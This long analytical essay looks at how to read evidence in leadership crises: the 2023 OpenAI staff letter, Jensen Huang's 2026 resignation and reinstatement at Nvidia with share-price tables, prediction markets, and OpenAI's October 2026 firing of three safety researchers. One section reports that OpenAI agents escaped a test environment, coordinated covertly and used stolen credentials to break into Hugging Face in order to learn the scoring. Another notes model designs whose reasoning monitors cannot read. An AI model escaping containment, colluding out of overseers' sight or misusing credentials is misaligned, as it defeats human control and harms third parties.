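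Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI #8* argues that many of the employees who didn't sign were gone six months later, and suggests that holding out had something to do with it. Karpathy, Leike and Aschenbrenner had all left by then. But Karpathy said no particular event had prompted his departure, and Leike resigned because he thought OpenAI was neglecting safety. Aschenbrenner's case is the most troubling. He said that before OpenAI fired him, a lawyer asked whether he was loyal to the company and what he had been doing during the board crisis. OpenAI told employees that it had fired him for leaking, but he said the company also made clear that a major reason was a memo about security he had sent the old board.

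The evidence suggests that anger at the board and fear for the company produced most of the signatures, and that the share sale strengthened both. Pressure to sign probably explains many of the later signatures, but it can't easily explain the first few hundred, because at that stage many other employees hadn't signed either.

### Reading a near-unanimous petition

Murati thought Altman had deceived her. Campbell mainly wanted to avoid Microsoft. Others admired Altman and would have followed him anywhere. All of them signed because the letter let them answer several different questions with a single yes: whether the directors should go, whether Altman should return, and whether the signer was prepared to leave.

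The letter is fairly clear evidence that few people at OpenAI still thought on Monday that the board could run the company, since even Leike and Aschenbrenner wanted the directors to resign. It is much weaker evidence that employees trusted Altman. They were comparing OpenAI under him with whatever they expected to be left without him, and someone who believed every charge against him could still have preferred him to a collapse.

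No one knows how many of the 747 signers would have left. The Irish Times reported that the directors were ready to test the threat, and they had some reason to doubt it, since the signers had said only that they "may" leave. But losing even a few dozen key researchers would have been enough to put the board in trouble.

A secret ballot with a separate question on each demand would have revealed far more about staff opinion than the letter did. So would the times at which people signed, because the tenth person to sign takes a risk that the seven-hundredth doesn't. Opinion may also have changed afterward. Six months later, Goldman (2024) wrote in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* that the united company of November already looked like a distant memory. Some people who were critics by then may have hidden their doubts in 2023. Others had new grievances, such as the exit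 agreements, or a promise of computing power for safety research that Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had decided not to keep.

The directors seem to have misread opinion in the opposite direction. Murati and Sutskever, two of Altman's most senior colleagues, had privately made serious complaints about him, and the directors acted as though both would stand by those complaints in public. Both meant what they had told the board, but within three days they had signed the letter demanding that it resign.

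## Share prices and prediction markets during a leadership crisis

OpenAI's directors had to judge support for their decision from heart emojis, signatures on an open letter and phone calls. Directors of a listed company can also watch the share price, as can their critics. When investors sell after a chief executive leaves, commentators treat the fall in price as a verdict on the board's decision, and shareholders, employees and politicians cite it when they press the directors to reverse that decision.

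Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that train and run AI models. Its co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on Thursday 12 November 2026, and the board reinstated him on Monday 23 November.

### Why a price is hard to read as a verdict

A falling share price gives directors reason to worry, because shareholders can sue them or vote them out. Employees lose money too, since technology companies pay them partly in shares. An engineer who held $1 million of Nvidia shares the day before the company announced Huang's resignation had about $723,000 seven trading days later. A loss like that makes an outside offer more attractive, whatever she thinks of the chief executive.

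The price also depends on what investors expect the board to do next. Suppose everyone knows that a company is worth $165 a share with its founder in charge and $120 without him. The board has dismissed him and will rehire him only if the price falls below $130. Traders who expect him to stay away should pay $120, but at that price the board will rehire him and the shares will be worth $165. If traders pay $165 instead, the board will not rehire him and the shares will be worth only $120. No price therefore equals what the shares would be worth after the board responded to it.

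Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Simpson Prescott showed in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010) that prices can become less informative when observers act on them.

Real boards don't follow such a rigid rule, so traders can settle on a price in between. If they gave the founder a 40 percent chance of returning, they would pay $138. An observer who measured the founder's value to the company by the fall from $165 would get $27 a share instead of the true $45, because the price already allows for the chance that the board will give in.

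### From the resignation to the reinstatement

MarketWatch reported in *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026) that US officials suspected that a businesswoman who had had a relationship with Huang was spying for China, and that the board was investigating whether he had compromised national security or revealed company secrets. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that month that the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy, and President Trump later said Blanche had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, according to Huamani and Madhani's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026).

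The directors opened their investigation on Sunday 8 November and expressed confidence in Huang. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* that this confidence lasted four days. On Wednesday The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was preparing to fire him. The directors met late into the night but announced nothing. *Nvidia falls more than 8% after hours* (FXNews Markets Desk, 2026) cites Reuters for the size of that evening's fall. Investors were therefore already reacting to reports of a decision the board had not announced.

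On Thursday morning Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones became the company's first board chairman. The board thanked Huang for his "immeasurable contributions" and did not mention the allegations.

| Date | Closing price | Change | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 11 Nov | about $174 | | Reports that the board may remove Huang |
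| Thu 12 Nov | $166.19 | −4.3% | Nvidia announces the resignation |
| Fri 13 Nov | about $163 | about −2% | The bank HSBC downgrades the shares |
| Mon 16 Nov | about $156 | −4.1% | New US limits on Chinese firms' access to advanced chips |
| Tue 17 Nov | about $155 | slightly down | Huang offers to return and the board refuses; strong results |
| Wed 18 Nov | about $151 | −2.9% | An early gain on the results disappears |
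| Thu 19 Nov | $145.98 | −3.3% | The wider market falls |
| Fri 20 Nov | $125.53 | −14.0% | Report of an accounting inquiry; Trump calls for Huang's return |
| Mon 23 Nov | about $165 | +31.5% | The board reinstates Huang |

The exact closing price for 12 November comes from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026), the one for the 19th from EconoTimes' *Nvidia Ends at $145.98 as Shares Hit a Fresh 52-Week Low* (2026), and the one for the 20th from Phillips's *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008* (2026). The approximate prices are calculated from reported percentage changes, some of which the news aggregator Semblen collected in *AI and chip stocks fall before Nvidia earnings*. For the 23rd, Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026) reports a gain of 31.48 percent, which implies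 a price of $165.05, while 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026) gives $164.50.

On the 12th, the shares fell as low as $148.80, about 14 percent below the previous close, before recovering most of the loss. Some of that drop repeated the previous night's fall. Investors seem to have thought the damage was limited to Nvidia, since shares in two competitors, AMD and Broadcom, each rose more than 5 percent that day. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager, told Xinhua that if Nvidia's chips stopped being the best, customers would buy someone else's.

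Nvidia's shares fell 12.75 percent over the five trading days to 13 November while the main indexes rose (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise*, 2026). By my calculation from the closing prices, more than half of that loss came before Wednesday's close, when Huang was still in the job. Ehsan (2026), in *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022*, blamed the board's investigation, a report that billions of dollars' worth of chips had reached China, and bad inflation figures, so keeping Huang under investigation also cost shareholders money.

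On Tuesday 17 November Huang wrote on X that he would be "honored" to return if the board thought it best for the company. Hours later, Jones told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate him and had hired the search firm Heidrick & Struggles to find a successor. Nvidia also reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, above the roughly $109 billion analysts had expected, and raised its growth forecast. The shares rose in premarket trading on Wednesday but ended the day lower. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told MarketWatch that nobody was in a hurry to buy until they knew who the next chief executive would be.

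Nvidia's shares fell most on Friday 20 November, after Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, was examining the company's accounting. Such a fall is poor evidence that the accounts are wrong. Phillips recalled that Nvidia's shares fell 81 percent in the year after it disclosed an SEC inquiry in 2002, which ended without a fine. The dot-com boom was collapsing at the time, so the inquiry can't explain all of that earlier fall.

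Trump said the same Friday that he would like Huang to "make a big apology and go back," and he called for the reinstatement again on Sunday night. The board announced it on Monday morning, and the shares opened at $165.57. Huamani and Madhani called this a 33 percent rise, although it is closer to 32 percent measured from Friday's close.

### What the trillion dollars measured

The rise on 23 November added nearly $1 trillion to Nvidia's market value. Several estimates of Huang's worth could be drawn from the share price, and *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (Hong, 2026) used the most obvious one.

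Huang's departure appeared to have cost shareholders about $600 billion at Thursday's low and about $180 billion by the close. By the following Friday, the loss since 11 November had reached $1.16 trillion. In between, investors had learned about the SEC inquiry, the new chip rules and the search for a successor, but little about Huang's abilities. That Friday's fall, set off by a report about accounting, made up more than 40 percent of the total loss.

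MarketWatch noted that the shares were under pressure before the scandal because investors questioned whether demand for AI would last. The stock had already fallen for several weeks when Huang resigned, so some of the later selling would probably have happened anyway.

The Monday rise is a cleaner measurement, since Huang's reinstatement was plainly the day's main news for Nvidia. But the board announced at the same time that, based on what the US government had told it, his return posed no national security risk. An investor who didn't care who ran Nvidia could have bought shares because that announcement made a damaging confrontation with Washington less likely.

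The rise may also understate the package's value, because some investors had probably expected it. If they gave Huang a 20 percent chance of returning on Friday, then Friday's price already included a fifth of the benefit. The $39.50 gain would be the other four-fifths, and the full benefit would be

39.50 / 0.8 ≈ $49 a share.

Nobody knows what chance investors gave him. Jones had ruled out his return, but the president had just called for it.

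AMD's share price suggests that investors were not simply pricing Huang's skill as a manager. When he left, AMD rose 5.9 percent as investors looked for companies that might gain at Nvidia's expense. By the same reasoning, his return should have hurt AMD, but its shares rose 6.9 percent. CoreWeave and Dell, which depend on Nvidia's chips, each gained more than 20 percent, and the memory maker Micron gained about 19 percent.

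Investors were evidently revaluing much of the AI industry. One possible reason is that Nvidia invests in many of its customers. After the resignation, Thomas Hayes, chair of the investment firm Great Hill Capital, had argued that the financing and guarantees that Nvidia and Huang provided were "now over." Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip sell-off deepens* (2026) quotes him as calling this a "short-term death blow to the industry." If investors agreed, Huang's return would have been good news even for Nvidia's rivals that sell to the same customers. But simple relief could have produced the same pattern after two weeks of falling share prices across the industry.

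HSBC's downgrade shows how quickly a share price can influence expert opinion, or at least seem to. On 13 November the bank cut its forecast for the shares from $360 to $170, a few dollars above where they were trading. The analysts may have had good reasons, since they had just learned that the company had lost its founder. But an investor who took both the fall in the share price and the new forecast as evidence against the board could easily have counted the same news twice.

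### Separating the price, the petition and the president

Supporters started an online petition for Huang's return. Huamani and Madhani reported that it drew many signatures from current and former employees, investors and others in Silicon Valley, including Elon Musk. They gave no total, so the petition is little help in estimating what share of Nvidia's tens of thousands of employees wanted him back.

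It was also weaker than the OpenAI staff letter, because the signers asked for Huang's return, whereas OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave and had somewhere to go. Huang owned only about 3.6 percent of Nvidia, so he could not overrule the directors himself, as Mullenweg probably could at Automattic.

The board's refusal on 17 November helps separate the possible influences, because the shares had already fallen about 10 percent from their 11 November close. Over the next three trading days, the shares fell another 19 percent and Trump joined in publicly. Because both happened over the same days, timing alone can't show which mattered more.

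The direct evidence points to Trump. He told CNBC that his intervention was "very important," that the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do," and that he was, in effect, represented at its meeting. Trump likes to take credit, and he declined to say whether he had called in. But the directors also acknowledged that information from senior government officials was a reason for their decision. Nvidia needs the government's permission to sell advanced chips to some countries, and officials were already investigating its business, so the directors had strong reasons to take the president's wishes seriously.

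The share price may have influenced the board partly through the president. Peck (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, wrote that Huang's departure had sent the stock market into a correction (usually a fall of at least 10 percent from its peak). Trump justified the reinstatement by citing the needs of both Nvidia and "the American Economy." A president who wants a rising market has a reason to intervene when the country's best-known chip company loses more than a quarter of its value. But Trump is also personally close to Huang and might have backed him even if the shares had held steady.

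The evidence supports a rough ranking of what influenced the board, although Steve Sosnick, chief strategist at Interactive Brokers, said it would be "impossible to know" how far the administration and shareholders had each intervened. Trump's role is well documented, and the fall in the share price gave both him and shareholders a strong argument. There is much less reason to think that the petition changed any director's mind, except perhaps by showing that employees would welcome Huang back.

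The directors gave different reasons. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* that they had held several discussions with Huang and were satisfied with his candor and ability to lead. They also relied on the government's input about national security. A committee of independent directors would continue the board's investigation. The directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, which Jones said was in the best interests of stockholders, employees, partners and customers.

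Governance experts told CBS News that the reversal undermined the directors' credibility and raised doubts about whether they would enforce the company's rules (*Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said*, 2026). One prominent expert said it showed a "lack of courage." Jeremy Roberts, of the advisory firm Infotech, told Hong that the board was in effect tolerating "an executive leader who misleads them," and asked what would happen if Huang had not disclosed everything.

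The board can reasonably deny that it merely caved in. The government knew things about the suspected espionage that the directors could not find out, and its assurance was relevant to the main question they were investigating. The directors would have been neglecting their shareholders if they had ignored that assurance and a loss of more than $1 trillion. Waiting was damaging too, because a search for a new chief executive can take months.

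But the president was publicly asking for a particular result, so the government was not a neutral adviser. Directors also normally hold a chief executive to a higher standard than a lack of evidence that he broke the law. The critics' best point is that the board restored Huang before its investigation had finished. If the committee now finds something serious, the directors will have to remove him a second time or explain why they won't. Huang was also still due to answer questions from three House committees.

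The share price was good evidence that Huang's absence was costly, or at least that investors feared it was. It could not settle the disagreement, because traders had no special knowledge of whether he had revealed company secrets.

### What the markets said about Altman in 2023

OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly, so people looked to Microsoft's. Microsoft's shares fell about 1.7 percent on Friday 17 November 2023, when the news broke in the last hour of trading. They rose about 2 percent on Monday to a record close, after Nadella had offered to hire Altman and his colleagues.

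Microsoft's shares may have risen on Monday because investors approved of Nadella's plan, but the rise is weak evidence that they did. The company was worth about $2.8 trillion, more than 200 times what it had invested in OpenAI, and its shares often move by 1 or 2 percent in a day. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index also rose by about 1 percent that Monday. At most, the share price showed that investors expected Microsoft to come out of the crisis reasonably well, which they could have expected whether Altman returned to OpenAI or moved to Microsoft.

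The pending share sale played a similar role for OpenAI's staff, although its price did not fall day by day. OpenAI's board gave way in less than half the time Nvidia's took, so a rapid reversal does not require a public share price.

In prediction markets, people could bet directly on what would happen to Altman by trading contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs. If a contract pays $1 when Altman returns and trades at 50 cents, traders collectively give him roughly a 50 percent chance of returning. On Manifold, a site that used play money, anyone could write a question, and its author normally judged the outcome.

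At one point during the weekend, after the press had reported talks about Altman's return, Manifold's users gave him a 50 percent chance of returning as chief executive and a 38 percent chance of starting another AI company. He returned on Tuesday and did not start a rival.

A common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecast of Altman's return scores

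(1 − 0.5)² = 0.25,

which is what anyone could have earned by tossing a coin. The other forecast scores 0.38², or about 0.14, where lower is better. Two forecasts are far too few to judge a market by. Fifty percent was also a sensible estimate at the time, since the talks came close to success on Saturday, failed on Sunday and succeeded on Tuesday. A reader who relied on sources close to Altman would probably have been more confident on Saturday and then more surprised on Sunday.

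The two questions also didn't clearly cover the possibility that Altman would run Microsoft's new subsidiary. The second question's creator might have had to decide whether that counted as starting a company, in which case traders would have been betting partly on that person's reading of the wording.

This problem was much worse for questions about why the board had fired Altman. At least one user found Manifold's multiple-choice markets on this chaotic. The answers overlapped, because a director who objected to Altman's dishonesty about safety would have both dishonesty and safety as reasons. The best evidence also took more than two years to come out, so traders in a market that closed within a few weeks could be rewarded only for predicting what its author would believe by then. The market's prices could not have been a reliable guide to the directors' motives, though they might have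 fairly summarized current opinion.

### When traders know too much, or want to mislead

Markets have one advantage over a series of public endorsements in that later participants still have a reason to act on their own evidence. In the earlier cascade example, Carol copied Ann and Bob although her own evidence pointed the other way. Suppose that instead of endorsing the chief executive, the three trade a contract that pays $1 if he deserves support. Each has evidence that is right 70 percent of the time. Ann and Bob both buy, and the price rises to about 84 cents. Carol's unfavorable evidence lowers her estimate to 70 percent, so she sells. The next trader learns from her sale but would have learned nothing from her endorsement.

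Prediction markets pool information well only if traders have evidence of their own. On the weekend after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, most people who traded on his return were presumably reading the same few news reports, and may have counted one source several times.

A few people had much better evidence. Altman and Murati apparently knew on Sunday evening, hours before the press did, that the talks were failing. They, or anyone they told, could have bet against Altman's return while other traders still thought it likely. The published messages show no sign that anyone did.

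Bets by insiders would have made the price more accurate, which is why some economists are relaxed about insider trading in prediction markets. The objection to it is stronger in a leadership crisis than in most settings, because insiders can also influence the result. A director with a large bet on Altman's return would have had a private reason to vote for it. An adviser could have placed a bet, leaked a story that moved the price, and sold before anyone checked the story.

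The sums at Nvidia were much larger. A trader who had known on Friday 20 November what the board would announce on Monday could have made 31 percent. US law forbids insiders to trade shares on such knowledge, and the SEC can examine brokers' records afterward. Those rules did not protect the users of a play-money site.

Traders can manipulate a prediction market without inside knowledge. Suppose Altman's supporters wanted undecided employees to believe he was about to return, and a small real-money market put his chances at 50 percent, with each contract paying $1 if he did. Suppose they bought 1,000 contracts at an average of 65 cents, pushing the price from 50 to 80 cents. If 50 percent was the right estimate, they could expect to lose 15 cents on each contract, or $150 in all, a trivial cost for a headline that Altman's odds had jumped to 80 percent.

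Other traders could profit by selling until the price fell back, and in a busy market they probably would. An attempted manipulation can even attract better-informed traders by giving them someone to bet against. But traders have to correct the price before it changes what people do. If employees turned down other jobs because they believed the 80 percent figure, Altman's chances would have improved, and traders who sold at 80 cents could have lost money even though the price was too high when they sold.

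## Disputes whose evidence cannot be published

Traders who sold Nvidia shares in November 2026 could not check whether Huang had revealed company secrets, because only the board and the government had the evidence. Safety disputes inside AI companies often have the same problem. If a company accuses an employee of mishandling secrets, she usually can't publish them to defend herself unless whistleblower law protects her. The company may also be unable to prove its accusation without revealing the secrets.

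Outsiders then have only each side's word, which is worth very little. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a company fired a researcher for breaking rules or for raising safety concerns. If the researcher did break rules, there is perhaps a 95 percent chance that the company will say so. If the real reason was her concerns, the company may still blame a breach of rules, say 90 percent of the time. The company's statement should therefore raise the reader's estimate that rule-breaking was the reason from 50 percent to only

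0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51 percent.

The researcher's denial should move the estimate about as little in the other direction. Readers therefore end up roughly at their original estimate, which depends on what they already thought of the company and of people like the researcher. A reader who hears only one side for a week and forgets to discount it will also favor whoever spoke first.

Secrecy also makes silence harder to interpret. Suppose a company with good evidence for its charge would publish it 80 percent of the time if it were free to, while a company without any has nothing to publish. If the company stays silent, a reader who started at even odds should now put the odds at 5 to 1 that it has no good evidence. But if confidentiality lowers the chance of publication to 10 percent, the odds after silence are only about 1.1 to 1.

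### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August.

Two of the three researchers OpenAI later fired had worked on that investigation. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni was also involved. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

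The Wall Street Journal first reported on Thursday 1 October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers accused of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organization, according to Sinkewicz's summary, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). The Journal did not name the researchers at first but later added their names, citing anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the dismissals that day and said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." It did not identify the information or the recipient.

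For a week the public had only that version. Whoever tipped off the Journal may have wanted to shape the first impression, as some leakers apparently did in 2023, but nobody has established who it was. The three researchers deny it was them.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account on Thursday 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a public letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Those bodies could presumably ask to see the confidential evidence, whereas the public could not. The researchers described their careers before the allegations, which was sensible because most readers would have to judge them by reputation.

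Korbak, Wang and Balesni each also posted on X. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge. Wang urged employees to "take a stand now." Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

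OpenAI responded with an internal memo and, on Friday morning, a public statement on X. It wrote that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it did not fire people for raising concerns. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company also said it had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI told Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but still gave no example.

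| Claim | Who makes it | The other side's answer | What is unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak communicated improperly with METR | OpenAI, in a conversation with Korbak, by his account | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies of the time | What he told METR, and what the policies allowed |
| Balesni mishandled sensitive information | OpenAI, in its general charge against all three | He removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and checked with his managers | What the material contained, and what his managers approved |
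| Wang improperly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI, by Wang's account | She had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and opened one sensitive message by accident | Whether OpenAI's records support her |
| One of the three leaked a story about Astra, OpenAI's newest model family, to The Information | Rumor | None of them did, and the story damaged their work | Who leaked it |
| They shared a board-level memo | Rumor | OpenAI never raised this with them | Whether anyone shared such a memo |
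| OpenAI fired them for putting safety first | Balesni | OpenAI denies it | Whether OpenAI would have fired less outspoken employees for the same conduct |

The rumor about Astra concerned a design that might make the model harder to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of misbehavior. Some newer designs may do more of that reasoning in a form people can't read. Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree not to use such designs, and Korbak and colleagues wrote that the story undermined the effort. That gives them a plausible reason not to have leaked it, but doesn't rule out that they did.

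The two sides disagree less about what happened than their public statements suggest. Korbak talked to METR, Balesni shared edited material with people outside OpenAI, and Wang opened a message she should not have seen. The two sides mostly dispute whether OpenAI had permitted this conduct and why the company punished it. Even a complete copy of Korbak's messages might not settle whether his conduct was permitted, because the researchers say OpenAI was writing its policies during the investigation, so there may have been no clear rule for him to break.

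Both accounts could also be true. An employer can find a real violation and act on it only because the employee has been a nuisance. To test this, an outsider would want to know what prompted OpenAI's investigation and what happened to other employees who shared similar material or opened the wrong email. OpenAI could disclose much of that without revealing technical secrets, so confidentiality can explain only part of its silence. Employees' privacy and the risk of a lawsuit may explain some of the rest.

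Like the charge OpenAI's board made against Altman in 2023, OpenAI's charge alleged a loss of trust without citing an incident. The researchers ended their letter with the slogan employees had posted in support of Altman, "OpenAI is nothing without its people." No comparable staff revolt has come to light this time. Three researchers are easier to replace than a chief executive, and nobody is known to have offered to hire the whole staff if they quit.

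### What earlier disputes add

Readers who distrusted OpenAI's explanation could point to 2024, when it dismissed the researchers Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever. According to Zvi's summary of his account, Aschenbrenner had already received an official warning for sending the board his security memo.

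Earlier in 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed plans for erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called this "absolutely false," according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

The pattern is some reason to scrutinize OpenAI's explanation in October, but it is weaker evidence than a list of names makes it seem. No public finding supports the employee in any of the earlier disputes. Someone who sided with Aschenbrenner because she already distrusted OpenAI, and then treats his case as evidence for Korbak's, has counted her distrust twice. A manager who already thinks safety researchers are prone to leaking makes the same mistake when he cites the 2024 dismissals as proof.

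### METR as an outside fact-finder

METR settled important facts about the Hugging Face attack that outsiders could not have worked out from OpenAI's announcement. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test rather than steal the answers. That conclusion is less certain than the numbers, because METR had to infer the agents' aims from what they did and wrote.

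The report investigated one attack and left open what OpenAI had known about earlier incidents. In questions to the company dated 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited researchers who suggested that OpenAI had learned by June that its agents had hijacked a German website. The senator asked when the company first knew that agents might be using other sites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this.

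METR is also badly placed to judge the dismissals. It knows what Korbak told it, but it may not know what OpenAI's rules allowed or what else the company found. And because METR was the other party to the conversations, if it said that Korbak had behaved properly, a skeptic could reply that it had benefited from his openness.

OpenAI had legitimate reasons to control what its staff told investigators. Details of the attack could have helped other hackers, and details of its models could have helped competitors. But about five weeks after the report came out, OpenAI fired Korbak, METR's main contact. He says he was fired over how he dealt with METR. Unless employees know what he did wrong, the next person in that job has good reason to tell investigators less, even if Korbak broke a clear and sensible rule.

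The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to limit METR's access, although Altman had promised in September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI responded that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors. Altman's promise is easier to check than the reasons for the firings, provided the company discloses what the assessors may see and publish.

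As of early December, neither side appears to have released documents that would settle the dispute. Such documents might eventually come out in court. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state could ask for the company's communications with METR, much as Musk's lawyers obtained Altman's texts. In the meantime, the lawsuit gives OpenAI another reason to say little about those communications.

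### Do resignations spread?

Some safety staff chose to leave that autumn. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). In the debate that followed, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put his personal estimate of the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

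By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken." Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. OpenAI's leaders had responded similarly when Jan Leike left in 2024. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes a post in which Altman and Brockman reaffirmed their commitment to safety and wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy."

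When several people leave within weeks, the timing alone does not show that each exit prompted the next. In May 2024, Leike announced his resignation immediately after Sutskever announced his, Fortune (2024) reported. Leike may have been following Sutskever, but the two had led the same team and watched the same events, so they could have reached the same decision separately.

A wave of departures can have a shared cause, without people copying one another. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who left OpenAI, favored this explanation. About half of the company's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and he told the magazine he suspected many of them shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready to handle it. His own worries about the culture dated from before Altman's firing. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*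 describes a similar cycle at Meta, Google and Twitter, in which executives hired idealistic people to build safeguards, lost interest and cut the team's funding, and some of those people then spoke out.

Lawfare published an argument that the 2024 departures were alarming regardless of what the people leaving could reveal. The reasoning was that people who believe AI may be catastrophic give up a good chance to prevent catastrophe when they leave a leading lab, so they would leave only if they thought the lab had abandoned safety. The argument has some force, but several of those who left gave up less than it assumes. Leike moved to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded his own company to work on safe AI. People also give up less by leaving after their colleagues have gone, because a safety team that has lost half its members can do less. Outsiders can therefore learn more from the first resignation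 than from the tenth, even if all ten people are equally sincere.

Chance alone can also produce a cluster. Suppose the leading labs have 100 safety researchers whose resignation would make the news, and each has a 1 percent chance of leaving in any month, independently of the others. On average, one would leave each month, but three or more would leave in about 8 percent of months, or about once a year. In the same week that The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired its safety executive, a researcher resigned over advertising in ChatGPT and an engineer posted publicly about the threat from AI. The three had different complaints, and little connects them apart from when they made the news.

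To tell copying from a shared cause, a researcher would first need to know when people decided to leave, which can be months before they announce it. If Leike had told his manager in April that he was leaving, Sutskever's announcement in May could not have caused that decision, though it might still have affected the timing. Messages, job applications and notes from exit interviews would help establish when people decided.

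The next step would be to compare people who faced the same event but had different ties to those who left. Suppose a lab cuts computing power for safety work, and 12 percent of the affected researchers resign within three months. If the rate is about the same whether or not a close colleague had already left, the cut probably caused the resignations. If it is 20 percent among those who lost a close colleague and 6 percent among the rest, the earlier exits may have influenced the later ones. But friends often share opinions, so the gap could still come from views they held beforehand.

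Researchers could get around this by studying exits for unrelated reasons. When someone leaves because her husband has taken a job abroad, her departure is not evidence about the lab's safety. If her teammates then resign more often than similar people on other teams, they are probably reacting to the loss of a colleague, as in a run. This can't be an information cascade, because her exit gave them no judgment to copy. To look for a cascade, a researcher would compare exits by colleagues who made their objections known with exits by equally close colleagues who did not. Even then, someone who resigned after reading a detailed criticism might have been persuaded by its evidence rather than by its author's departure.

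Nobody has published such data for the exits of 2026. The public evidence points more toward a shared cause. Coxon and Robinson worked for different companies, so neither lost a teammate when the other left. Both had lived through a summer of security incidents, and concern was already widespread. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had backed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, and Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. Several of Coxon's colleagues publicly endorsed his concerns but stayed at Anthropic, and the visible agreement with him didn't produce a matching wave of resignations.

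Researchers also had reasons to stay and argue. Curi describes how staff helped push OpenAI toward supporting regulation, and notes that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group some of them had criticized. An OpenAI spokesperson said that internal debate was good but that the company's technology ultimately drove its positions. If the October dismissals convinced employees that arguing had become dangerous, some would leave and others would keep quiet. The dismissals would then be a shared cause of any later resignations, even though none of the three people dismissed had chosen to go.

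Later departures will be even harder to interpret. On 8 October, the day the three published their letter, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Someone who resigned the following week could have been responding to Bengio, to the dismissals, to Robinson or to something seen at work months before.

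## What a crisis communication plan for an AI lab should contain

OpenAI's directors had an announcement ready when they fired Altman, but they seem to have prepared very little for the hours that followed. A crisis communication plan settles in advance who will speak, to whom, when and on what evidence, since few people decide these things well while their colleagues are resigning. Most of the plan is easy to carry out, but it is harder to show a successor the evidence before the vote and to promise to publish an investigator's findings.

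### What the labs have already promised

After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board adopted governance guidelines, tightened its rules on conflicts of interest and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Later in 2024, the company published its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, which set its rules for developing more dangerous models, let staff report breaches anonymously. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

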